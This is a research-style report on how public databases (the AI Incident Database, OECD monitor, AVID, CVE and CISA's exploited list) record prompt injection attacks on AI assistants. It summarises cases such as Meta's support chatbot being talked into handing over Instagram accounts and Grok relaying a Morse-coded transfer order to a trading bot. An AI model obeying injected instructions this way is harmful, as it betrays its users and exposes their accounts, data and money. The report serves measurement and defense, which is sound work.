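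However, companies also work hard to protect confidential data, and sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in the records, so defense alone evidently doesn't keep a risk out of public databases. Its effect on vulnerability records is also hard to predict, because a company that takes injection seriously may fix flaws quietly before anyone writes them up, or it may pay outside researchers to find flaws and end up publishing more.

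Several companies have nevertheless repeated the explanation as though OWASP had established it. Invicti tells readers that low counts mean the defenses are working. Citadelo, a security-testing company, goes further, writing that exploitation of prompt injection in production is "getting increasingly rare". The records can't show a decline, because OWASP has no comparable count from an earlier year. The explanation could still be right, but it also suits companies that sell defenses, including some that sponsor the OWASP project, so there is good reason to want better evidence.

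Companies that monitor their own AI systems have the evidence. They could report how many injections they saw, how many the model followed and how many did damage. If defense is the main reason for the low count, attempts should be common, but fewer should succeed at companies with stronger protection. Poorly defended products should also account for more than their share of the public cases.

Another explanation is that the source databases leave out most of what is known about prompt injection. Harm databases such as the AI Incident Database exclude demonstrations, which make up nearly all the prompt injection records in ATLAS. OWASP could test this by running its classifiers on collections that accept demonstrations to see whether prompt injection ranks higher. It almost certainly would in ATLAS, where it accounts for about 40% of the case studies. But MITRE is selective about its cases,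 so a fair test would need several such collections.

Vulnerability databases have a different gap. Many assistants run on the vendor's own servers, and flaws that the vendor can fix there without asking customers to install anything often get no CVE. Some do, such as EchoLeak in Copilot, which is a hosted service. Vendors could measure the gap by publishing how many prompt injection reports they accepted for hosted products and how many of those received a CVE. Outsiders could repeat OWASP's count using only software that customers install. If prompt injection still ranked low, missing CVEs for hosted services could not be the main reason for its low rank.

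Criminals may also have easier options. DeepSeek's database had no password and the McDonald's chatbot had a very weak one, so an attacker could get in without writing a hidden message and hoping that a model obeyed it. If this is the main reason, companies should find few serious injection attempts in their logs, even against poorly defended systems, whereas OWASP's explanation implies many failed attempts. Wilson seems to expect many, since he told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them.

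The last possibility is that prompt injections are already in the 6,639 records under other names. OWASP's categories mix causes with consequences. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, impacts at the center and amplifiers in between. Excessive agency and improper output handling are among the amplifiers. They usually don't begin an attack, but they can make a successful injection lead to a dangerous action or a leak instead of just a wrong answer. One attack can therefore involve several categories.

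In EchoLeak, for example, the prompt injection led to a leak, which is sensitive information disclosure. OWASP's own round-up calls EchoLeak "command injection". A classifier that had to choose one category from a short description could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure. Similar choices across the collection would lower the count for prompt injection and raise the counts for its consequences. Excessive agency and information disclosure rank high, which fits this explanation, but they would also rank high if those problems were common for other reasons.

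This possibility is the easiest to check because it requires no new incidents. Reviewers could draw a random sample of records that the classifiers placed in other categories, read the original reports, and note the cause and the consequence separately. If 6,000 records were in other categories and 3% of them had begun with an injection, the count would miss 180 prompt injections. At that rate, a sample of 500 would include about 15 such records and estimate the share to within roughly 1.5 percentage points. Since the plausible range for prompt injection already runs from fourth place to eighteenth, a correction of that size could put it back in the top ten on incidents alone.

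## Using harm databases: the AI Incident Database and its relatives

The AI Incident Database is a good place to look for prompt injections only if they hurt someone. Its editors collect events in which an AI system contributed to harm, whatever the technique, so hijacked chatbots appear alongside car crashes, deepfakes and invented legal citations. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, whose second version came out on October 1, 2026.

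### Reports, incidents, issues and variants

In this database, a report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a researcher's blog post. An incident is the editors' short account of one bounded event, with a number, title, date and description. One incident can have many reports, because the editors normally attach new documents to it when another newspaper covers the event or a victim later sues.

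An issue is a hazard or weakness that nobody has yet tied to a harmful event. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. The website groups variants under the first incident, so an attack repeated a hundred times on one chatbot may appear as a single incident. Editors can also record both a campaign and one attack within it, if the smaller event has its own date, victim or consequences.

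Counting reports as incidents inflates the total. On June 9, 2026, eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) found at least 1,500 incidents but 6,330 reports, and its author wondered what the rest were. Only 403 were issue reports. The other 5,927 are presumably sources attached to incidents, about four per incident. The database is also growing quickly. It had just over 750 incidents when its editors published *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

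### The five-question test

To accept an event as an incident, an editor has to answer yes to five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The third question editors ask is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. In the guide's example, a company's AI program exposes employee data because of ordinary access controls, so the case is out of scope. By that reasoning, DeepSeek's open database from the OWASP round-up is also out of scope.

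The fourth question excludes most prompt injections. By default, editors leave out proof-of-concept demonstrations that led to no harm and classify a paper about a theoretical attack as an issue. A vulnerability report becomes an incident when attackers use the weakness, when a real target comes close to harm, or when the system gives someone access or data they shouldn't have. Editors may make exceptions to these defaults if a source documents an event that passes the test.

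An incident counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a victim from sending money to a scammer who cloned a relative's voice. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't count, so a hostile message caught by an email assistant's own filter normally isn't near harm. The Amazon Q attack would probably qualify, because the malicious release reached real users and, under the guide, a "failed step" can be the reason that harm didn't follow.

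This rule makes the database harder to use as evidence about defenses. Suppose criminals send the same hostile email to two companies, and only one company's assistant blocks it. The database could list the theft at the other company as an incident, but it would usually omit the blocked attempt, even if the company that blocked it published every detail.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much a catalog leaves out if it requires real harm. The paper collects 199 incidents involving AI agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and includes demonstrations on shipped products as well as real harm. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. A catalog that admitted only harmful incidents would therefore keep just ten attacks from this collection, some of which may not be prompt injections.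 These numbers depend on what researchers and journalists chose to publish.

### Three cases

The table applies the five questions to a laboratory demonstration, a flaw the vendor fixed before anyone was known to have used it, and an attack with victims.

| Question | 2023 research paper | EchoLeak | Meta's support chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific event? | No | Only the researchers' own test | Yes, a series of account takeovers |
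| Identifiable AI system? | Yes, applications built on language models | Yes, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes |
| AI helped cause harm? | No harm to cause | No harm to cause | Yes, it reportedly changed account details |
| Harm or near harm? | No | No known victim | Yes, people lost control of accounts |
| Adequate evidence? | Of a weakness | Of a weakness | Yes, press reports and Meta's response |
| Result | Issue | Issue | Incident |

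The database lists the paper as *Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023). The paper helped explain indirect injection as a class of attack but is not itself an incident, and the database stores it as a report with no associated incident.

EchoLeak fails the test for the same reason, although it was a flaw in a widely used product. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reports that the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but that Microsoft fixed it before it became public and no customers were known to have been compromised. Severity scores measure what an attacker could do, while the database's test concerns what happened, so a brief injury to someone's reputation can qualify when a critical flaw doesn't.

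The database has at least two reports on EchoLeak, the Dark Reading article and BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Neither page links to an incident, whereas a report that belongs to one has a link above the text, as Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) does. The two EchoLeak articles are therefore probably issue reports, and since no incident groups them, anyone counting reports would count the flaw twice.

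It is just as easy to make the opposite error and count several flaws as one. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover GPT-5 Jailbreak and Zero-Click AI Agent Attacks* (2025) is also one report with no associated incident, but it covers a jailbreak of GPT-5, three injection attacks by Zenity on different products, and a poisoned calendar invitation that let researchers control a smart home through Gemini. Issue reports are useful for finding demonstrations, but counting them doesn't give the number of flaws.

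The third case is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510*. Around May 31, 2026, hackers reportedly persuaded Meta's support chatbot to change the email addresses on other people's Instagram accounts, which let them take over the accounts. Targets included the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta had introduced the chatbot in March with the power to resolve account problems "from start to finish", including password resets.

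It is less clear that this was a prompt injection, and the record's title and description don't use the term. If Meta had instructed the chatbot to verify identities and the hackers' messages overrode that instruction, it was a direct injection. If the chatbot had no such instruction, it did what its developer allowed, and the fault was in its permissions. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes a trick that bypassed identity verification, which fits the first reading better. But the OECD text is a machine-written summary of news coverage, so a compiler who includes the case should mark its classification as uncertain.

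### Searching for prompt injections

As of December 2026, at least two incidents in the AI Incident Database have the exact phrase "prompt injection" in their titles. In *Incident 352*, Twitter users hijacked a bot that posted about remote jobs, and in *Incident 473*, early testers got Bing Chat to reveal its built-in instructions, but neither incident involved theft.

The clearest case of theft, *Incident 1556*, doesn't have "prompt injection" in its title. Someone reportedly sent a digital membership token to a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The same person then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot, an automated trading system. The decoded message was an order to transfer tokens, and Bankrbot reportedly carried it out. Only one of the attached reports calls this a prompt injection.

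| Incident | Date in record | Where the phrase appears | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 | September 15, 2022 | Title | Users made the bot repeat their phrases |
| 473 | February 8, 2023 | Title | Bing Chat disclosed its instructions |
| 1556 | May 4, 2026 | An attached report | Transfer of tokens worth about $150,000 to $200,000 |
| 1510 | May 31, 2026 (approximate) | Neither title nor description | Hackers took over Instagram accounts |

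Incident 1556 is particularly valuable because ATLAS lists no prompt injection case in which a model demonstrably obeyed a hostile party. A title search would miss it and instead return two early cases that caused little or no damage.

For a better count, the compiler should use the Discover page, which the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* describes as a search of incident text and metadata. The compiler should set it to show incidents instead of reports and record the search terms and date. Useful additional terms include "hidden instructions", "hijacked", "tricked" and "manipulated". These will return many irrelevant records, so someone has to read the results. For example, in Incident 1210, listed on the AI Incident Database's *GitHub* page, malicious software packages reportedly used AI coding agents to steal data. It is unclear from the title whether the attackers injected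 instructions or ran the agents themselves.

Category filters could miss some newer incidents. Incidents 352 and 473 both have a machine-assigned label for security vulnerabilities and attacks, but the pages for 1510 and 1556 do not. The "deployer" field can also mislead, because it covers anyone who used the system in the event, including attackers. For Incident 1510, it lists "hackers" next to Meta and Instagram.

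### Records that don't seem to fit the rule

Incident 473 appears to break the current rule. A Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Bing Chat to disclose its instructions, and the record names Microsoft as the harmed party without describing any loss. An editor could defend the record by noting that the guide accepts actual unauthorized disclosure, but this disclosure had no obvious consequence beyond embarrassment. The case for Incident 352 is slightly stronger, because strangers took control of a live public account and the guide accepts short-lived damage to a reputation.

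Older records like these reflect rules that were still developing. The database describes its criteria as "adaptive", meaning that editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed the separate category for issues in 2022, after editors had already edited more than 1,800 reports. Until then, the database had no category for findings that mattered but had harmed nobody. The 2026 guide applies to new records and those under active revision, and leaves older ones to planned cleanup projects, so an old record can remain an incident even if an editor might reject it today.

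Age doesn't explain every exception. *Incident 1218*, from July 2025, concerns a flaw that let people read files through Microsoft 365 Copilot without leaving an entry in the audit log. It isn't a prompt injection, but as with EchoLeak, a researcher found a flaw in Copilot, Microsoft fixed it, and the record identifies no particular victim. The database may have treated the two differently because ordinary use could trigger the logging flaw, so customers' logs may already have been incomplete. Still, someone compiling a catalog can't assume that every recent incident had a confirmed victim.

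Some records have extra fields that help with this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed questions for annotators about whether an event was a test or demonstration, who conducted it and under what conditions. An older CSET field separates harm from near misses. Its counts cover only 100 incidents, of which 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

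### The OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because software builds it from news articles. In late November 2026 it listed about 19,273 incidents and hazards. According to Globaia's summary of the OECD's 2024 definitions, an incident involves actual harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to harm. Near misses are hazards under this scheme, but the AI Incident Database counts them as incidents.

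The monitor applies its definitions inconsistently to prompt injection. OECD's *Vulnerability in GenAI Chatbots Exposed by Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) covers a study in which 88% of participants could trick a chatbot into revealing sensitive information, and treats it as a source of plausible future harm. But OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024) classifies demonstrations at a security conference as an incident, citing "actual exploitation". Later that month, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) called another researcher's finding a "realized" attack. The software seems to take a vivid account of a demonstration as evidence of a crime, and its incident label doesn't establish that a prompt injection had a victim.

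The monitor can still include attempts that a harm rule would exclude. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) describes a plaintiff who hid instructions in court filings to influence any AI system that reviewed them. The court doesn't use AI, so no model read the instructions when the court reviewed the filings. The AI Incident Database would probably reject the case because no AI system helped bring anyone close to harm, but the case is a rare public example of someone trying an injection for personal advantage.

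The AIAAIC Repository accepts controversies as well as incidents, so an entry may describe a public argument about an AI product without any event that would pass the five questions. Its entries need the same check for an actual attack before they go into a dataset.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database and adds no events of its own. *Incident View* explains that a language model classifies the raw reports, and *Incident Timeline* arranges the results by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, though some errors probably remain. The severity ratings may help a compiler decide what to read first, but citing the tracker and the database as two independent sources would be a mistake. The OECD monitor is a separate collection that often covers the same events,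 including the Bing Chat, Grok and Instagram cases.

### Allegations and corrections

None of these catalogs rules on disputed claims as a court would. Atherton and McGregor state that the AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every claim. Its titles use "reportedly" or "allegedly" for unproven claims, while editors can state an official finding or a company's admission directly. A program that removes those qualifiers to shorten titles presents allegations as facts.

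The Instagram case shows why a dataset should also record who made each claim. Incident 1510 includes Meta's statement that it had resolved the problem, but The Next Web reported that more users lost access the day after that statement, and that members of the hackers' Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. In the Grok case, the tokens are worth $200,000 in one attached report and $150,000 in the other.

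Errors of this kind are common in reports about AI agents. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incidents they had found through web searches against the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as first recorded and corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was reported in a headline as an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The AI Incident Database's editors may reclassify or remove an incident when later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, so a compiler should record the date of each download and check important records again before publishing.

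## Using AVID and the vulnerability registers: which prompt injections get an identifier

Vulnerability databases record product flaws whether or not the flaws have hurt anyone, so they include many findings that harm databases exclude. The two most important for prompt injection are AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) and the CVE system, which covers all kinds of software. A CVE number makes a prompt injection easy to trace across catalogs, but many prompt injections never get one. Whether they do often depends more on who had to install the fix than on how dangerous the attack was.

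### What AVID contains

AVID has two kinds of record. A vulnerability describes a way in which an AI system fails, and a report describes one example of that failure, with evidence. For example, the vulnerability AVID-2022-V001 concerns gender bias in the language model BERT, and two reports measure the bias in different settings. These terms can confuse people used to the AI Incident Database, where a report is a source document. AVID also uses "issue" differently, and its *Base Classes* defines an issue as a report based on one sample or a handful, the least quantitative of four report types.

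AVID used to add both vulnerabilities and reports, but Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID*, as part of a 2026 relaunch, that all new entries would be reports for the time being because the field hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* and call for clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI. A chart of AVID's vulnerabilities by year would therefore go flat while the database was growing quickly.

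Anyone can submit a report through a form or propose one directly on GitHub, and the AVID team reviews what comes in through the form. Much of the recent growth comes from imports, however. The relaunch added 277 reports drawn from four kinds of source:

- digests of CVEs in the software used to build AI systems
- test results from automated tools such as garak, which probes language models for weaknesses
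- published CVEs for OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the ATLAS add-on case
- failures reported by companies such as Wiz and Mindgard

Majumdar promised a new release every week or two, and the 2026 report numbers have since reached at least 1,296. Report 1,296, for example, was imported from a 2023 CVE and describes an SQL injection in AnythingLLM. Another 2026 report, number 1,285, covers a 2023 cross-site scripting flaw, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, in the machine-learning platform MLDB. AVID's "reason for inclusion" in both cases is essentially that the bug is in software used for AI. Neither attack depends on a model following instructions. The year in an AVID number also doesn't show how old the flaw is.

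Majumdar gives no total for prompt injection. At least one of the new reports qualifies, AVID-2026-R0018, in which an injection into GPT Academic lets the attacker run code. There are probably others among the OpenClaw CVEs and the test results, but finding them requires reading the entries. A report imported from a CVE duplicates a record that the compiler may already have. A garak test result usually shows that a model failed the test, which isn't enough by itself for the label "demonstrated".

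AVID's categories only partly help in finding prompt injections. The original taxonomy, which the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes, has one view for auditors, sorted by effect, and one for developers, sorted by stage of development. Its top-level effects are security, ethics and performance, which are too broad to isolate prompt injection. Since the relaunch, users can also sort records by other schemes, including ATLAS techniques, so the ATLAS code for prompt injection is worth trying first. The relaunch also added tools that import ATLAS case studies and CVE entries, and one that drafts a report from a single web address. One researcher's blog post could therefore appear in three catalogs without anyone checking it a second time.

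### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program's public *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, let numbering authorities decide whether to assign a CVE identifier. These are organizations that may assign CVEs within an agreed scope, and for many products the authority is the vendor.

Under the CVE rules, the vendor has first refusal on assigning a number. If a flaw is public and the vendor declines to assign one or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another authority to assign a number within a further 72 hours. If the flaw isn't public yet and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. A researcher can therefore get a CVE over a vendor's objection, but this takes patience and knowledge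 of the procedure, and publishing a blog post is quicker.

Authorities should assign a number when they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within their scope. For prompt injection, much depends on the first condition, because the program defines a vulnerability as something that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or breaks a security policy, written or unwritten. An assistant that emails private files to a stranger on the stranger's instructions clearly qualifies. A chatbot persuaded to write a rude poem probably doesn't, unless the vendor had promised that this couldn't happen.

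The rules also discourage assigning CVEs for getting past "inherently imperfect" detection. Many companies put a filter in front of a model to catch hostile instructions, and attackers keep finding wordings that the filter misses. A new wording that gets through shouldn't normally get a CVE unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. This is sensible for a register of software flaws, which would otherwise fill up with rewordings of the same attack. But the CVE list could then include only the first of many successful injections against a product.

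### Installed tools and web assistants

A researcher might find that the same text hidden in a document makes both an installed coding tool and a browser-based chatbot leak their users' files. The coding tool's vendor can publish a new version, but users need to know about the flaw because they stay exposed until they install the update. The chatbot's vendor can change its own servers and protect every user the same day. The CVE Program tells authorities to disclose a flaw and assign it a number when people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk.

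That reason for a CVE largely disappears for the chatbot. Authorities should also disclose and number flaws that could cause significant harm, but the vendor usually decides whether a flaw in its own product meets that standard. The rules forbid numbering a flaw that the authority doesn't intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone else is expected to publish it. A vendor can therefore fix a hosted assistant quietly, follow most of the rules, and leave no CVE record for outsiders to count.

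The CVE rules don't let a vendor refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology, such as a cloud service or AI. They include a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records in which every known affected product is fully hosted. Some companies do assign identifiers to flaws in hosted products. Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24301 to CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's website. According to The Hacker News, the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak also has a CVE. If Microsoft had two records and a rival had none, the difference would reflect the companies' publishing habits more than the relative safety of their assistants.

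The need for customers to update can lead a company to disclose even a flaw it found internally. An employee of GitLab, which makes software for managing code, discovered that untrusted content could lead its AI code reviewer to expose information from projects the user wasn't authorized to see. GitLab published the flaw as CVE-2026-15077 on July 29, 2026, with instructions to upgrade. The company would have had much less reason to disclose it if the reviewer had existed only as a hosted service.

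Even where vendors publish everything, the number of CVEs doesn't show how many attack methods exist or how many products are affected. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, the numbering depends on whether that product can be used securely. If it can, each insecure implementation gets its own CVE, and if it can't, one CVE covers them all. Whether anyone can build a secure assistant on a language model is an open question, and a strict reader of the rules who thinks the answer is no could argue for one CVE for all prompt injection. In practice, the authorities that assign CVEs number each product's flaw separately, and the rules support this when an authority is unsure.

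One product can also have several CVEs. OpenHuman, a personal assistant, has one for injected instructions that arrive through connected accounts such as Gmail and another for injected instructions in the descriptions of outside tools. Version 0.57.13 fixed both, so they count as one fix but two routes into the product.

### Severity scores and weakness classes

A CVE record must name an affected product and describe the flaw. According to CISA, NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies the CVE list and adds product names, measures of impact and a search engine. GitHub's Advisory Database for open-source software combines CVEs with advisories that originate on GitHub. On May 5, 2026, it had 29,827 GitHub-reviewed advisories, grouped by the package manager used to install the software, such as npm or pip.

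This makes GitHub's database a good source for agent frameworks and coding tools, but a poor one for commercial web assistants. It can also include flaws that have an advisory but no CVE. Its advisories may be more detailed than the CVE record, which can be a drawback. vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, a page that summarizes CVEs of one type, notes that the advisory for OpenHuman's connected-accounts flaw includes steps to reproduce the attack and several versions of the hostile text. Anyone compiling a catalog should remove these, as with the prompts in ATLAS.

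Severity usually appears as a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much data is at stake, and a formula converts the answers into a score. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, reproduces full CVE records, which show who assigned each score. CISA added scores to four records that Salesforce had published without them. Amazon scored a flaw in its Strands Agents Tools under two versions of CVSS and got 8.8 and 7.5.

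CVSS scores are hard to compare across prompt injections. A flaw in Millie, a customer-service chatbot from 1millionbot, scored 8.7. It let users get answers outside the bot's intended subject and run unrelated tasks at the company's expense. The GitLab flaw, which could expose information from other people's projects, scored 4.3. Different scorers rated the two flaws, using different versions of CVSS, and the GitLab attacker needed an account, but few security teams would consider the Millie flaw more severe. The Millie record also lists version 3.6.0 as both the affected version and the one that contains the fix.

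Each record should also have a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The relevant class for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines this weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE added the class in November 2024, so a flaw published earlier couldn't have had it when it was published.

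The definition of CWE-1427 fits direct injection best. MITRE advises people assigning classes that a different class might be needed for jailbreaking, or for prompts built from third-party sources that the product shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Following that advice strictly could exclude many of the attacks security teams worry about most. Assigners don't seem to follow it strictly, since vuln.today describes four of the ten most recent records in the class as indirect prompt injections. Others may have followed it and chosen another class, and a search for CWE-1427 wouldn't find those records.

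### Searching by phrase and by class

Someone compiling a catalog can search CVE records for the phrase "prompt injection" or for the class CWE-1427. Eight full records from GCVE's page, all in that class, provide a small test of the phrase search.

| Record | Contains "prompt injection"? | In CWE-1427? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Yes | Yes |
| Windsurf, a coding tool | Yes | Yes |
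| 1millionbot's Millie | Yes | Yes |
| GitLab's AI code reviewer | No | Yes |
| Salesforce Agentforce Vibes (two records) | No | Yes |
| Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder (two records) | No | Yes |

The phrase search would miss five of the eight. All five use the official name of the class instead, so adding "LLM prompting" to the search finds them. But the four Salesforce descriptions give only the type of flaw, its effect and the affected versions. They omit where the hostile text comes from, so a tester would learn little from them without the vendor's own notice. Salesforce published all four within 16 minutes on November 4, 2025. Because they make up half of this sample, the miss rate of five in eight shouldn't be applied to the whole CVE list.

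Loosening the search phrase to "injection" brings in unrelated flaws, because it also matches SQL injection, command injection and code injection, which are all common in AI software. AVID's AnythingLLM report would match, as would several of the flaws on CISA's list, described below. The narrower phrase also has borderline matches. The Millie flaw, for example, involves a user evading a chatbot's restrictions. It belongs in a dataset that follows NIST in counting jailbreaks, but arguably not in one about attackers and victims.

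Searching by class also produces errors. EchoLeak, probably the best-known prompt injection with a CVE, isn't among the 2025 records in GCVE's copy of the class. The search also wrongly includes CVE-2026-106020, a flaw in Johnson Controls building-control software that lets an attacker make a program load the attacker's file in place of the real one. No language model is involved. The class for that kind of flaw is CWE-427, so someone may have typed an extra digit.

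The number of records in this class differs by site. GCVE's copy has 19, the newest from August 2026. vuln.today has 17, although its newest is from November 6. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, on a site run by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, has 29, the newest from November 11. A few days of new records are unlikely to explain the gap of 12 between vuln.today and CIRCL, so the sites are presumably collecting or updating records differently. Anyone who reports a count for this class needs to give both the site and the date.

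At this scale, it is still manageable to run both searches and read every result. For flaws with neither the phrase nor the class, the best remaining method is to search by product name, beginning with assistants and coding tools that other catalogs mention. The CVE references in ATLAS are a good start.

### CISA's list of exploited flaws

A reader looking for prompt injections that criminals have used might start with CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. A 2026 copy on CIRCL's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* had 1,713 entries. US federal agencies must act on each listing, now under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update.

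The list includes AI software, but the bugs are conventional ones. The table shows four examples involving Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to language models.

| Added | Product | CVE | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Remote code execution |
| March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection |
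| June 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection |
| August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection |

In these cases the attacker sends code or commands to a server, which runs them without needing a language model. After the first Langflow flaw became known, attackers used it to install programs that mine cryptocurrency, according to SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*. The LiteLLM flaw let users with an account supply commands to two test functions, as Particle's *CISA Adds LiteLLM Command‑Injection Flaw to Known Exploited Vulnerabilities List* describes. The August flaw didn't require an account, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

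*CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that in September CISA again listed LiteLLM, along with Starlette and Kestra, general-purpose software that AI systems often rely on. The headline is fair, but these listings are not evidence about attacks on models. In November CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labeling medical images. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers' own AI agents discovered the flaw.

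None of these is known to be a prompt injection, and vuln.today marks none of its 17 CWE-1427 records as on CISA's list. It seems likely that the list contained no prompt injections as of November 2026. The records don't prove this, because many injections are not classified under CWE-1427, but a confirmed prompt injection on the list would have been big news in the security press.

CISA's criteria fit prompt injection badly, so a lack of listings doesn't show that criminals don't use it. A flaw in a hosted assistant may have no CVE, and if the vendor has already fixed it, agencies have nothing to install. CISA also defines active exploitation as someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. An assistant that reads a hostile email and forwards a file is using its normal functions, and it is debatable whether a sentence in an email counts as malicious code. The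 theft from the Bankrbot trading system, described earlier, would probably fail on all of these points.

Evidence is also easier to collect for conventional bugs. Researchers at the security company Sysdig recorded attempts to exploit the second Langflow flaw using honeypots, which are decoy machines that log what attackers do to them. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that the attempts began within 20 hours of disclosure. A decoy for prompt injection would need a working assistant, a plausible inbox and an attacker who wanted to send it messages.

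CISA also publishes a less familiar signal about exploitation, in a field it adds to many CVE records. The value is "none" when CISA knows of no exploitation or public proof of concept, and "poc" when there is a proof of concept. Of the eight records in the search test, seven have "none" and the Windsurf record has "poc". CISA made each assessment within a day of publication and may not have revised it, so "none" doesn't show that nobody has attacked the product since.

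Other sites can overstate the evidence behind a CISA listing. GCVE (2026) republishes CISA's entry for the second Langflow flaw with the signal "successful_exploitation" and a confidence of 0.80, although a CISA listing is evidence only of an attempt. A compiler who imports that field would record every listing as a successful attack. CIRCL shows CISA's list next to others, including those of the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the nonprofit Shadowserver. Checking all of them for a prompt injection takes little extra work, but the compiler still has to trace each entry to a description of what the attackers did.

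## Using researcher blogs and curated trackers

The first public account of a prompt injection is usually a blog post by the person or company that found it. Catalog entries are often based on these posts, so the posts are worth checking when an entry lacks detail or conflicts with one in another catalog.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and cites one source for each. Those sources show how much the field depends on researchers' blog posts.

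| Source cited | Attacks and studies |
|---|---|
| Security companies | 15 |
| Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher | 12 |
| Other academic papers | 6 |
| News outlets | 2 |
| Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger | 1 |

One researcher supplied a third of the collection, and none of the sources is a CVE record or an entry in a harm database.

Researchers have reasons to publish first and at length. A detailed post builds their reputation or brings in customers, and it doesn't have to meet an editor's test for harm. A vendor's notice can be much shorter because it mainly tells customers what to install. Once a disclosure deadline has passed, a researcher can also publish a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed.

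Publication can come months after discovery. The security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, but didn't publish its account until September 22. Willison had already named the attack in a September 12 post.

### How the main blogs choose what to publish

In August 2025, Rehberger ran a daily series on his blog, Embrace The Red, about AI agents, especially those that write code. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the series aims to raise awareness and covers both flaws that vendors fixed and cases where vendors didn't respond.

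Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of them about 15 named products. The coding tool Windsurf has four posts, and Amp, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q have three each. These counts depend on which tools Rehberger tested and how he divided his findings into posts, so they don't show which product is least secure. According to one title, he spent $500 to test Devin, and researchers probably test products less when they are expensive or closed to outsiders.

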